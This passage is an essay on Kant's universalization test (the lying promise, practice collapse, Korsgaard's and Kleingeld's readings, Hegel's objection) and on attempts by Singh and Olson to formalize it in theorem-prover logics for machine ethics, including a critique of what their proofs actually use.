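# Predicting the world in which everyone adopts a maxim: universalization tests for machines

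## The universalization test and the world it asks us to imagine

A universalization test judges an action by supposing that everyone acted on the same principle. People use a loose form of it when they object, "What if everybody did that?" The best-known strict form comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His rule, the Formula of Universal Law, is to act only on a principle that you can at the same time will as a universal law. A few lines later he restates the rule as acting as if your principle were to become, through your will, a law of nature.

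The formula has attracted people who want to build machines that reason about right and wrong. The main reason, according to Taylor Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), is that the formula mentions no particular act, so nobody has to list forbidden acts in advance. But a machine that applied it would need a description of an imaginary world in which everyone has adopted the principle, and would have to work out what people in that world do and believe. Philosophers disagree about where this description comes from, and about whether the verdict depends on what the agent believes about the imagined world or on what is true of it.

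### The lying promise

Kant's standard example, which he gives twice, is a promise that the speaker does not mean to keep. In the first version, a man in difficulty wonders whether he may make such a promise to escape. Kant first sets aside whether the lie would be prudent. Losing people's trust might later harm the man more than the lie helps him now, but any such effects come from one lie in the world as it is, and Kant thinks they have no bearing on duty. The man should ask whether he could be content to see his principle hold for everyone. He finds that he can will the lie but not a universal law of lying. Under such a law "there would properly be no promises", because people would not believe his stated intentions or, if they rashly did, would do the same to him, and so his principle "would destroy itself".

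The second telling is about a man who needs a loan. He knows that he cannot repay it, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a certain date. His principle is that when he believes he is short of money, he will borrow and promise to repay, although he knows that he never will. Kant turns this into a law for everyone who believes himself in distress. He concludes that the law would make impossible both the promise and "the end one might have in making it", since listeners would only laugh at such promises.

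The imagined law covers only people who think they are in need, so it does not make everybody lie all the time. The conclusion depends on a claim about how lenders would respond if all such borrowers behaved this way. That claim is easy to overlook because Kant's borrower sees the answer "right away".

### Maxims

Kant calls the principle a person acts on a "maxim". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives a maxim the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is an act, C the circumstances and E the purpose. In the borrower's maxim, the act is making a false promise of repayment, the circumstances are being short of money, and the purpose is to get some.

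A maxim has to include a purpose. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Christine Korsgaard (1985) treats the formula as a test of whether a person's reasons are good enough, and a maxim without a purpose leaves out the reason. She discusses Paul Dietrichson's example of a mother whose rule is to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not yet a proper maxim, because low weight alone does not explain why anyone would do it. She substitutes the example of a mother who, to get enough sleep, kills children that cry at night more than average.

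Authors disagree about whether a maxim should include circumstances. Lavanya Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, includes them, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Olson leaves them out because a person can tailor the circumstances until the maxim passes, a known weakness of the test. Singh gives the example of a maxim of lying for easy money whenever one is called John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only people called John Doe would lie, and trust in general would hardly suffer. The test could exclude morally irrelevant circumstances, such as a person's name, but this requires a way to decide which circumstances are relevant, which Singh lists as an unsolved limitation. Leaving circumstances out also has a drawback. Olson accepts that context plays a role in moral reasoning and hopes to find a safe way to put it back.

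### Practices and their collapse

Promising, unlike walking or eating, works only among people who share certain rules. Korsgaard calls it a practice, a term she takes from John Rawls. A practice is a rule-governed social activity, and unless some institution enforces it, it exists only as long as people generally acknowledge and follow its rules. Making, accepting and keeping a promise are all actions within the practice. Without it, a man could still say "I will repay you", but he would not be promising anything.

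Practices can therefore end. Korsgaard explains that a practice has a standard purpose, which it stops serving when everyone breaks its rules. In the case of loans, lenders stop accepting promises of repayment, and people either stop lending or find some other way to make sure they get their money back. The practice, in her phrase, "goes out of business". This is usually called collapse, meaning that a practice ends because too few people still rely on it. Killing cannot collapse in this way because it depends only on the laws of nature and remains possible however many people do it.

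Korsgaard concedes that the exact conditions under which a practice exists are hard to state. A practice can survive some violation, since people break promises every day and promising goes on, but she holds that it can't survive universal violation. She names no threshold between these two levels, and the false-promise maxim falls somewhere between them if only needy borrowers act on it.

### What kind of contradiction?

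Kant says that a bad maxim contradicts itself once it becomes a universal law. Korsgaard sorts interpretations of "contradicts" into three kinds.

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act could not exist in the universalized world, where everyone adopts the maxim. Suppose the maxim is to make a false promise of repayment when in need. In the universalized world, everyone in need would make such promises, yet promises of repayment would not exist.

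On the practical reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in that world. The borrower wants money, and he will not get it by making a promise that nobody believes.

The teleological reading appeals to natural purposes. On this view, promising exists to create trust and cooperation, and it would be badly suited to that purpose if everyone made false promises.

Korsgaard notes that the three readings are very close when a maxim abuses a practice, because each starts from the collapse of that practice. They differ over acts such as killing, which she thinks the practical reading handles better than the other two. She says her best argument for the practical reading, though, is that it uses the same sense of contradiction Kant relies on when he explains why anyone who wills an end must also will the means. Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading for their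 formal systems.

The contradiction is supposed to arise only when the borrower combines his maxim with the world he wills. He plans to use a promise to get money, but he also wills a world in which promises get nobody any money. A world without promises is possible, and the maxim of false promising is not contradictory by itself, since people act on it successfully all the time.

Kant also distinguishes two ways a maxim can fail. Some maxims, such as that of the lying promise, cannot be thought of as universal laws. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception. Other maxims describe a world that could exist but that no rational person could will, which is a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a comfortable man who decides never to help anyone. Humanity could survive under such a law, Kant says, but the man would sometimes need help himself, and he would have willed a law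 that left him no hope of getting it. Kant argues in a similar way against a person who neglects his talents.

On the practical reading, a maxim fails in both cases because the universalized world would defeat a purpose. In a contradiction in conception, this is the purpose stated in the maxim, such as getting the money in the case of the lying promise. In a contradiction in the will, it is a purpose that every rational agent has, whatever else it wants. Korsgaard's suggested candidates are an agent's general ability to achieve its ends and its freedom to take up new ones. A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, such as the duty never to make lying promises, which allows no exceptions for the sake of what one happens to want. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

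### The test as four steps

Philosophers, O'Neill and Rawls among them, have read the formula as a decision procedure. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a person formulates the maxim, recasts it as a law of nature, asks whether it is conceivable in a world governed by that law, and finally asks whether he could rationally will to act on it there. For a machine it is more useful to cut the procedure slightly differently, so that the forecast gets a step of its own:

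1. State the maxim.
2. Suppose that everyone adopts it.
3. Predict what follows.
4. Check whether the act still works, that is, whether it still achieves its purpose in the predicted world.

A machine can carry out the second step almost mechanically. Olson's example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to her friend Jan. The universal version cannot have the whole world lying to Jan, so Olson replaces the names with variables. The result is that every agent who wants travel money makes a false promise to some agent or other. (Stating the maxim well in the first place is harder, and Olson assumes that someone has already done it.)

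Now look at what that universal law contains. It mentions people who want money and it mentions false promises. It does not mention whether anybody believes the promises, and without that there is no way to tell whether Karli gets her money. Olson therefore has to supply three facts from outside:

- Somebody other than Karli also wants money to travel.
- A promise of repayment brings in money only if the person who hears it believes it.
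- People believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

With these facts in place, the contradiction follows in a few lines. Without the last one the proof fails, even though the maxim and its universal version are unchanged. Singh's proof that lying is wrong needs a similar addition, which she calls the "convention of trust": if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. She regards this as common sense, and perhaps it is, but it is a claim about how people behave, and the maxim does not imply it.

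People in the universalized world also have to find out what everyone is doing. If every needy borrower lied but lenders never learned of it, the lenders would go on lending and the false promise would go on working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy addresses this by appealing to the law of nature, on the grounds that if everyone lies by natural necessity, we may assume that the fact is widely known. Singh needs a similar assumption in a different proof, about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. She assumes that when everyone adopts a maxim, everyone also believes that everyone else has adopted it, and she calls this the heaviest assumption in that proof.

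Contradictions in the will also depend on outside facts. To show that it is wrong never to help others, Olson has to assume that every agent wants leisure and that no agent survives without help from someone else.

A world model is the set of facts and causal rules from which a person or machine predicts the universalized world. Kant may seem to deny that anyone needs much of one, since he writes that he needs "no well-informed shrewdness" to see what duty requires, and that a person "inexperienced in regard to the course of the world" can apply the test. There are two ways to reconcile this with the role of lenders' beliefs. The necessary facts may be so ordinary that everybody knows them, or the collapse of promising may follow from what a promise is rather than from facts of experience. Kant's own practice does not settle which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes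 that many of the specific duties he later defends apparently rely on general facts about human beings that we know from experience, although some interpreters think he is using idealized models instead. The first answer is of little help for a machine, which has the ordinary facts that adults take for granted only if somebody wrote them in or it learned them from data.

### Judging by beliefs, by evidence or by the facts

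If a verdict depends on a world model, and such models can be wrong, it matters whose model counts. Moral philosophers have terms for this, which they developed for ordinary decisions.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a standard drug, but the patient has a rare condition that makes the drug harmful, and no test or record could have revealed the condition. Derek Parfit, whose definitions appear in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, would say that whether the doctor acted wrongly depends on the sense of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. The doctor acted wrongly in this sense. An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent believed what the available evidence strongly supports, and that those beliefs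 were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's actual beliefs were true. The doctor did nothing wrong in either of these two senses.

If the patient's chart instead recorded the condition but the doctor had not read it, the prescription would be wrong relative to the evidence, though still not relative to what the doctor believes.

The Philosophers' Magazine questions whether these are different senses of "wrong". The word may have a single meaning, and we may just be asking what would be wrong given the facts, or given only what someone believes. But the essay finds "given only" hard to make sense of, because no small set of facts makes an act wrong regardless of everything else. Even a promise binds differently if someone forced the speaker to make it. The essay ends without endorsing an account. The labels are still useful because they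 record which information went into a judgement.

Parfit's definitions concern facts about the agent's situation, whereas a universalization test also relies on claims about a world that will never exist. The agent's beliefs can enter both the maxim and the prediction of that world. Kant's borrower acts when he *believes* himself to be in distress, so that belief is part of his maxim, and Kant says that a maxim often reflects the ignorance of the person who holds it. The belief that lenders would stop lending belongs to the prediction. Suppose a lending program's data wrongly indicate that lenders would keep accepting promises however many borrowers lied. The false-promise maxim passes the practical test relative to the program's beliefs but, if Kant is right about how lenders would respond, fails relative to the facts. The evidence-relative verdict depends on whether the data gave good reason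 for the mistake or the program misread them.

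## Collapse as part of what a promise is

Perhaps nobody needs to predict how lenders would behave. If promises by definition cannot exist where everyone in need promises falsely, then promising disappears from the borrower's universalized world. Kant would then be right that a person with no experience of the world can apply the test, and a machine could apply it with a definition of promising and no model of society.

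### Acts that exist only inside a practice

John Rawls, from whom Korsgaard takes the term "practice", explains in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) how an act can depend on rules for its existence. His example is baseball. Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a specially shaped piece of wood without a game, but they can steal a base or strike out only in a game, because the rules define those acts. Rawls thinks promising is like this, and that nobody could ever have promised anything without some understanding that people keep their promises.

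The philosopher John Searle called rules of this kind constitutive. They create new things to do, as the rules of chess do, whereas regulative rules govern things people could do anyway. Lorini and Żełaniec add that the acts constitutive rules create cannot even be conceived without them. The logical reading relies on a claim like this, since on that reading a maxim fails if the act could not exist in the universalized world. Willing universal false promising would be like willing that everyone steal bases in a world without baseball.

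Korsgaard lists Paul Dietrichson (1964), J. Kemp (1958) and Allen Wood (1972) among the defenders of the logical reading, though she supposes that hardly any of them held it in a pure form. Most were looking for something very like a logical impossibility. She grants that much of Kant's language supports their reading, for example when he writes that bad maxims destroy themselves or cannot be thought as laws. In *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, Stapleford (2007) goes further and argues that the logical reading is more faithful to the text than Korsgaard's.

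### The argument in numbered premises

The conceptual argument for collapse looks short, but only some of its premises are true by definition. Here each step carries a label:

1. Nobody can make a promise of repayment, sincere or false, unless the practice of making such promises exists. (*Definition.*)
2. The practice exists only while people accept such promises. (*Definition.*)
3. In the universalized world, everyone who needs money promises to repay a loan and does not mean to. (*What the test tells us to suppose.*)
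4. Everyone in that world knows this. (*Claim about people.*)
5. People who know this do not accept promises of repayment. (*Claim about people.*)
6. So the practice does not exist, and nobody can make the false promises that premise 3 has everyone making. (*Follows from the rest.*)

Premise 1 is fairly safe, even though some philosophers resist conventionalism about promise-keeping, which *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) defines as the view that the moral demands of promising depend on a social practice. They object that someone who breaks a promise wrongs a particular person, and that breaking the rules of a practice is too impersonal a wrong to explain this. But their objection concerns why breaking a promise is wrong, so a person could accept it and still think that there would be no promises without the practice.

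The rules of promising do not establish that if everyone breaks promises, nobody will accept them. They determine what counts as a promise, but not whether anybody still makes or accepts one. Rawls himself notes that blueprints for a practice do not make a practice, and that people must actually engage in it. In stating the logical reading, Korsgaard writes that promising "would have died out under stress of too many violations". That describes a process in which lenders lose money, learn from it and change their habits, and the definition of a promise does not imply that this would happen.

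Pauline Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, takes Kant to be spelling out the "necessary and immediate implications" of the law rather than what would probably happen over time. Kant assumes that people in the universalized world know the law, and she finds him saying so explicitly in lectures on natural law, where he discusses the related maxim of not keeping one's promises. A lender in such a world knows that the promise is false before the borrower has finished making it. Kleingeld argues that if both of them know the borrower will not keep his word, he cannot make a real promise at all.

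This improves the argument by making premise 5 almost a truth of logic, because nobody can believe a promise he knows to be false. It is not quite one, since a lender who could sue might accept a promise without believing it. But the argument now depends almost entirely on premise 4, and neither the maxim nor the concept of a practice implies that lenders know what borrowers intend. Rawls holds that people must know the rules of a practice, but someone can know the rules of promising without knowing that everyone in need is breaking them.

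Sesardić (*Philosophia*, 2020) is harsher about the whole argument, holding that none of the four inferential steps he counts in Kant's reasoning about false promises is adequately justified. That verdict seems too severe for the premises that only spell out what "promise" means, though fairer for those about what people know and do.

### Hegel's objection and the deposit

Suppose all the premises are true and promising would end. Hegel's objection is that this contradicts nothing.

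Hegel's target was another of Kant's examples, from the *Critique of Practical Reason*, in which a man considers keeping a deposit, property that someone has left in his care. If everyone kept such property, there would be no deposits. Hegel's reply, which Korsgaard takes from H. B. Acton's summary of an 1803 essay, is that a system without deposits is incompatible with one that has them but contains no contradiction of its own. Kant finds a contradiction only because he assumes that people want there to be deposits, and so assumes the institution of property. According to Hegel, the interesting question is why there should be property, and Kant does not answer it. Hegel made the same complaint about theft in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), insisting that a contradiction must be "a contradiction with something" (quoted by Kleingeld). If he is right, the test is empty, because it can rule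 out stealing only for people who already accept that property ought to exist.

Korsgaard agrees that a world without deposits is possible, but she finds the contradiction in what the man wills. He plans to use the deposit system while also willing a world without one. On the logical reading, his maxim presupposes a practice that its universal version removes. She thinks the practical reading gives an even better answer, because it doesn't have to assume that deposits are a good thing. The man himself wants them to exist as his means of getting rich.

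This answers Hegel, but only for the maxims of people who want to exploit a practice. Someone who kept a deposit in order to discredit the whole system would get what he wanted if everyone did the same, so on the practical reading, his maxim contains no contradiction. The answer also assumes that the practice would collapse. Korsgaard did not have to show this, because Hegel did not deny that deposits would disappear.

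Defenders of the teleological reading cannot use her answer. H. J. Paton, their main representative, says that universal false promising would destroy the mutual confidence that promises exist to produce. Korsgaard points out that he must then assume that human purposes cannot form a harmonious system without promises, which is the kind of assumption Hegel objected to.

F. H. Bradley, who followed Hegel, made the opposite objection, that the test forbids too much. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left, so the maxim of helping them would destroy itself just as the maxim of stealing does. A defender of the logical reading can reply that the maxim is really to help those who need it. People could still hold that maxim in a world where nobody needed help, though they would have no occasion to act on it. The reply is simpler on the practical reading, because the purpose of helping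 the poor is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose. So the disappearance of an act's object, or even of the act itself, counts against a maxim only if it defeats the agent's purpose.

### Killing and other natural acts

Even if the conceptual argument succeeds for promises, it covers only acts that depend on a practice. Korsgaard calls these conventional acts and contrasts them with natural acts such as killing, which depend on no practice that could collapse. In Dietrichson's example, a mother kills any baby below a certain weight. A world where every mother did the same would be horrible, but it would contain no logical contradiction.

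Dietrichson argued that nobody could *will* such a world, which makes the maxim a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replies that this yields the wrong kind of duty, since in the *Groundwork* contradictions in the will yield only imperfect duties. Even in Kant's later scheme, where the same test might yield some stricter duties, these would be duties of virtue, which nobody may enforce. But the duty not to kill a child leaves no latitude, and others may rightfully enforce it.

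This is Korsgaard's main reason for leaving the logical reading. On the practical reading, an act can remain possible but no longer achieve its purpose. She imagines someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the successful rival. If everyone killed to get jobs, killing would still leave people dead, but it would not secure anyone a job, because the next person who wanted the job would kill the new holder. Korsgaard treats staying alive as a condition of having the job, rather than as a separate purpose that the killing would defeat. She needs this answer because otherwise the verdict would depend on what else the agent wanted, and people with different desires would get different verdicts.

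She also suggests handling such cases by asking whether the social conditions that make the act worthwhile would survive. If everyone cheated on an entrance examination, many incompetent people would get in, and the school would choose its students by some other method. If murder became the usual way to get a job, perhaps nobody would be told who the candidates were, and people might even keep their jobs secret.

 

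These predictions are reasonable forecasts of what schools and employers would do, but they do not follow from the definition of an examination or a job. So the reading that handles killing better also relies more openly on knowledge of how people behave. It still does not handle every killing. Someone who kills for revenge wants only the victim's death, and he would still get it if all vengeful people did the same. Korsgaard refuses to add that he also wants to get away with it, because we do not know that he does, and because a killer willing to accept the consequences would still pass the test. She reaches a similar result for suicide, and admits that her reading does not explain what is wrong in either case.

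### Kleingeld's alternative

Kleingeld thinks both readings put the contradiction in the wrong place. Kant's formula requires people to act only on a maxim that they can *simultaneously* will as a universal law, but most paraphrases drop the adverb. On her reading, a person must be able to will the maxim as his own principle and, at the same time, as a universal law. A maxim fails if willing it as one contradicts willing it as the other.

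Kleingeld's simplest illustration is a person who wills that she eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate. This is a contradiction in the ordinary sense, since the person wills something and its opposite. Kant's borrower likewise wills that he get money by a false promise, and also wills a law under which nobody, including him, can get money that way. Kleingeld therefore needs no special practical sense of "contradiction". She also has a neat answer to Hegel, which is that the universal law contradicts the man's own maxim, and this contradiction doesn't depend on any belief in the value of promises.

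Her account still depends on the collapse, however. She says that the impossibility of acting on the maxim in the universalized world *produces* the contradiction but is not itself the contradiction. If false promises still worked in that world, the borrower could will both things without conflict. Her account therefore needs premises 4 and 5 as much as any other does.

Kleingeld's treatment of the man who never helps others does not require predicting anyone's reactions. Olson had to assume that no agent survives without help. Kleingeld instead includes more in the maxim, so that the man refuses to help others but wants them to help him when he needs it. A law under which nobody helps anybody directly contradicts that wish. The argument applies only to this ordinary kind of egoist, and she acknowledges that a man who neither gave nor accepted help would not face the same difficulty.

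Jens Timmermann (2018), in *A tale of two conflicts*, agrees with Kleingeld that "simultaneously" is important but denies that it takes the test out of the universalized world, because the agent must be understood as part of that world. He also suggests that something like her contradiction exists within the will of a person who acts immorally. Kleingeld denies this in her reply. On her view, the contradiction appears in moral reflection, when a person considers what he would be willing if he willed both his maxim and that it become a universal law. A man who simply lies and takes the money need not be contradicting himself. The dispute matters for understanding Kant, but on either view the borrower's maxim fails only if false promises would stop working.

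### How much the meaning of "promise" can settle

If everyone knows that every promise to repay a loan is false, then nobody can obtain a loan by getting a lender to believe such a promise. This conditional follows from the meanings of "know" and "believe" alone, so a machine could prove it without any data about lenders.

The condition is harder to establish. Kant's law covers people who believe themselves to be in distress, but other people borrow too. A merchant may want a loan to buy a second ship and intend to repay it. Kleingeld assumes that everyone in the universalized world knows that people asking for loans are making false promises, which leaves out the merchant. If he is included, a lender who cannot tell him from the liars may refuse them all, charge them all more, or demand security. The concept of a promise does not determine which of these the lender would do, or show that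 the damage would spread from loans to other promises, such as a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Korsgaard allows for this limit by saying that there would be no such thing as a promise "or anyway a repayment-promise".

Whether real lenders would stop lending depends on how people behave, which the maxim does not specify. Olson and Singh therefore supply the answer by hand, as an axiom.

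## Collapse written in as an axiom

A machine that merely checked maxims for consistency might forbid very little. The philosopher Thomas Powers warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that such a check could be vacuous, catching only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, and the borrower's maxim is not one of these. Powers considered strengthening the check with subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. Singh and Olson strengthen it with background axioms, factual assumptions that somebody writes by hand into a formal system. The machine then deduces a verdict from the maxim, a formal version of Kant's rule, and the axioms, one of which says when people stop believing each other. (Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also state their principles in a formal logic, but their test concerns what the agent can rationally believe.)

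The best argument for this approach is that everything can be inspected. Singh compares her system with Delphi, a program trained on a dataset of human decisions to make moral judgements. Early versions of Delphi answered that its user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. The answer wasn't based on an explicit moral theory, so nobody could say which premise was wrong. Singh uses Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover. A person types in definitions, axioms and a claim, and the program looks for a proof and checks every step. Isabelle can also list the facts that a proof uses, so a person who rejects a verdict can look for the assumption responsible.

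She adds that Kant's test needs less data than consequentialism. A consequentialist machine would have to trace an act's effects on everyone it touches, whereas her system treats an act that affects a million people the same as an act that affects one. Judging a maxim, she writes, "merely requires analyzing the hypothetical world in which the maxim is universalized". But most of the difficulty described in the previous sections lies in that analysis. Her machine needs little data because a person has already done the analysis and typed in the result.

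### Singh's definitions

Singh starts from Carmo and Jones's deontic logic, a logic of obligation. Every obligation in it has a context, so O{A|B} means "A is obligatory in context B". *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) gives the Isabelle code for this logic. The code declares a type for possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and sets out axioms for which states of affairs are obligatory in which contexts, such as the axiom that nothing impossible is obligatory in any context. The logic has no representation of people, promises or beliefs. Singh adds about 100 lines of code, including a representation of people.

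She represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), read as "In circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Her other definitions build on it:

- A person *s* wills the maxim if, at every world where C holds, *s* does A. In symbols, ∀w (C → A(s)).
- The maxim is effective for *s* if, at every world, G comes about if and only if *s* wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalizable for *s* if it is ineffective for *s* at every world where everyone wills it.

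The Formula of Universal Law then becomes the axiom that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable. Singh tested the axiom with Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples. Nitpick found a case in which the base logic held and the axiom did not, so adding the axiom strengthens the logic. It also found a model in which all the axioms were true, so they do not contradict each other.

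Singh restricted the axiom to "well-formed" maxims because she found, using the machine, that the logic became inconsistent if the axiom applied to maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. She had not seen philosophers discuss this restriction, and she presents it as an example of what they can learn from automation.

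Her definition of effectiveness leaves out causation. It requires only that the goal and the willing occur at the same worlds, which could happen without the willing causing the goal. Olson treats this as the main gap in her account and builds his own logic around causation.

### Lies and jokes

Critics of Kant have complained that his ban on lying would also ban jokes, since a person telling a funny story says things he knows to be false. Korsgaard answers that a lie, unlike a joke, works only if someone believes it. Singh writes this answer into her definitions, where both acts consist of knowingly uttering a falsehood, but only the goal of a lie requires that someone believe it.

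Her proof that lying is prohibited starts from five assumptions:

1. The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. It is well-formed.
3. It is a lie.
4. If everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. (This is the convention of trust.)
5. The circumstances hold at every world.

In the intended argument, everyone wills the maxim and its circumstances hold, so everyone utters the falsehood, and by the convention of trust nobody believes it. The liar therefore fails to achieve his goal, which required belief. Because the maxim is ineffective once universalized, the axiom prohibits it. A joker would also be disbelieved, but he would still get his laugh.

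The fifth assumption, which Singh calls a technical detail, changes who lies. In her system, circumstances are true or false of a whole world, not of one person in it. If "I am strapped for cash" is true at a world, it is true of everybody there, so everybody lies once everyone wills the maxim. Singh's universalized world therefore has no honest merchant, and the lender doesn't have the problem of telling him from the liars.

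The convention of trust also covers only cases in which everyone utters the *same* falsehood. If everyone said that the moon was made of cheese, presumably nobody would believe it. But each of Kant's borrowers says something different, that he himself will repay his own lender. To apply the convention to loans, somebody would have to treat all these promises as a single statement or write a broader axiom about statements of the same kind. The convention also does not apply when all but one person lies.

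### What the printed proof uses

Singh prints her proofs, so anyone can check which assumptions Isabelle used. The steps of the lying proof cite the first, second and fifth assumptions. They cite neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust, although Singh describes the proof as relying on both.

The reason seems to be her definition of a well-formed maxim. She wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances contain the act or the goal, so she requires two conditionals, "if C then G" and "if C then the agent does A", to be false at every world. In this logic a conditional is false at a world only if its first part is true and its second part is false. A well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances always hold, whose goal never comes about, and whose act the agent never performs. The lying proof assumes that the maxim is well-formed for every agent, so there is no world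 in which everyone wills it. The claim that it is ineffective in all such worlds is true only because there aren't any.

Any maxim that was well-formed for everyone would fail in the same way, including a joke. The joking proof also assumes that its maxim is well-formed for everyone, yet Isabelle proves from this that the joke is permissible. The proof's assumptions probably contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. Nitpick's consistency check would not have caught this, because it covered only the axioms and not the extra assumptions of each proof.

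The definition looks easy to repair. Singh could require only that each conditional be false at some world, and the argument about lying would then depend on the convention of trust after all. The error also partly supports her case for transparency, since nobody could find a comparable fault in Delphi by reading two figures. But Isabelle guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the definitions as typed, so a person still has to check that they mean what their author intended.

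### The murderer at the door

A murderer called Bill knocks and asks whether Sara, his intended victim, is at home. She is, and you could save her by saying she is out. Critics of Kant argue that his test forbids this lie, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing what people told them and would search the house anyway.

Korsgaard's reply, which Singh formalizes, is that Bill is a liar too. He cannot announce that he has come to kill Sara, so he must suppose that you do not know what he is. Even if everyone lied to murderers, Bill would not expect a lie from somebody who took him for an ordinary visitor, so the lie would still work. Korsgaard accepts that this does not cover a murderer who openly states his purpose. She thinks the right response to him is to refuse to answer.

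Singh gives the machine three assumptions about belief. The first is that Bill will believe Sara is out if you say so. The second is that people do not believe a statement they think is a lie. The third is that when everyone has adopted a maxim, people expect someone to act on it if they think he believes he is in the relevant circumstances. This last assumption makes Korsgaard's reply work, because Bill would expect you to lie only if he thought that *you* thought a murderer was at your door.

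It is the most careful treatment of belief in either system, because it separates what everyone does from what each person can tell about the others. Unfortunately, Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible without using any of the three assumptions, so the proof reaches Korsgaard's verdict but doesn't follow her reasoning. Singh notes that the assumptions go unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition.

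### Eight tests

Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formal system behaves as Kantian ethics should. She ran them on her own system, on the base logic with nothing added, and on a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Kroy's central idea was that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone.

The tests ask whether:

- the Formula of Universal Law adds something to the base logic;
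- obligations hold for all people alike;
- obligations never contradict each other;
- being obliged to do two things together amounts to being obliged to do each;
- the system prohibits acts that not everyone could perform at once;
- it represents maxims, and not just acts;
- it can prohibit conventional acts such as false promising;
- it can prohibit natural acts such as killing.

Singh's system passed all eight. Kroy's passed the first two and the base logic none.

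This evidence is weaker than the score suggests. Singh chose the tests and checked her system against them while she was building it. The base logic was bound to fail the first test, since it cannot be stronger than itself. The tests also overlap. Singh proves that a system that passes the fourth cannot have contradictory obligations, so it also passes the third. More seriously, none of the eight tests requires the system to permit anything. A system that prohibited every well-formed maxim could easily pass the last two. The results do show that Kroy's formula leaves out much of what philosophers find in Kant, including the agent's purpose.

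### Olson's logic

Olson wants the logic to express *why* a universalized maxim stops working, so his Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL) has three operators. Causes(X, Y) means that X, an agent's act or omission, brings about Y. Wills(a, Y) means that agent *a* aims at Y. For(X, Y) is the maxim "I will do X to achieve Y". In Olson's first example of a maxim, M, Karli makes Jan a false promise to get travel money.

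A transformation, UL(M), turns the maxim into a universal law. It replaces the agent, and anybody named in the purpose, with "every agent". Other people named in the act become "some agent". Karli's purpose mentions only herself, so the law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

Under Olson's strict rules for willing, an agent cannot will something and its opposite, and an agent who wills something also wills everything that follows from it. An agent who acts for a purpose is also committed to the claim that the act causes the purpose. Olson explains this last rule by saying that a rational agent must *take* the act to be a cause. But the rule as he writes it requires the act to *be* a cause, so nobody in FULL can act on a mistaken belief about means.

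The proof also needs the three background facts from the first section. Olson labels them B1 (somebody other than Karli wants travel money), B2 (a promise brings in money only if the listener believes it) and B3 (people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones). It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law, so she wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise.
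2. By B1, somebody else wants travel money. So she wills a world that contains at least one false promise.
3. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay, and she wills this too, because it follows from what she already wills.
4. By B2, promises do not bring anyone travel money there. In particular, her own false promise to Jan does not.
5. Since she cannot will opposites, she does not will that her false promise cause her to have the money.
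6. But she also wills to act on her maxim, and so she does will that her false promise cause her to have the money.
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

Like Korsgaard's reply to Hegel, this one places the contradiction in what Karli wills. It also specifies the causal link that has to break, which Singh's definition of effectiveness leaves out.

B1, the axiom that somebody else wants travel money, is less secure than it looks. Olson calls it a strong assumption and defends it by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody else shares her aim. But that shows only that somebody else *may* want travel money. The difference hardly matters in practice, since plenty of people want to travel.

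B3 causes more trouble because it lets the proof succeed even if Karli never imagines anyone else acting on her maxim. The universal law contributes only the existence of one false promise, at step 2, and Karli's own maxim already supplies one. Under Olson's rules, acting on a maxim entails doing the act, so by willing her maxim Karli wills that she make a false promise to Jan. By B3, nobody then believes promises. By B2, her promise therefore gets her nothing, and the contradiction follows.

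In Olson's system, B3 makes a single lie self-defeating, so the false promise fails before the test reaches the universalized world. For Kant, the maxim fails only when the borrower tries to will it for everyone.

### Murder and refusing to help

Olson's other two proofs depend more on the universal law. In one, adapted from Korsgaard's case of killing a rival for a job, Karli plans to murder Jan in order to be hired over her and keep the job. Because the purpose names Jan, the law covers every pair of rivals, so anyone who wants a job over somebody else kills that person. Olson adds that murdering rivals gets you a secure job only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the law that person kills Karli, so murdering Jan no longer secures her the job, and the contradiction follows as before. The proof needs the law because Karli's maxim alone doesn't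 imply that anyone will kill her.

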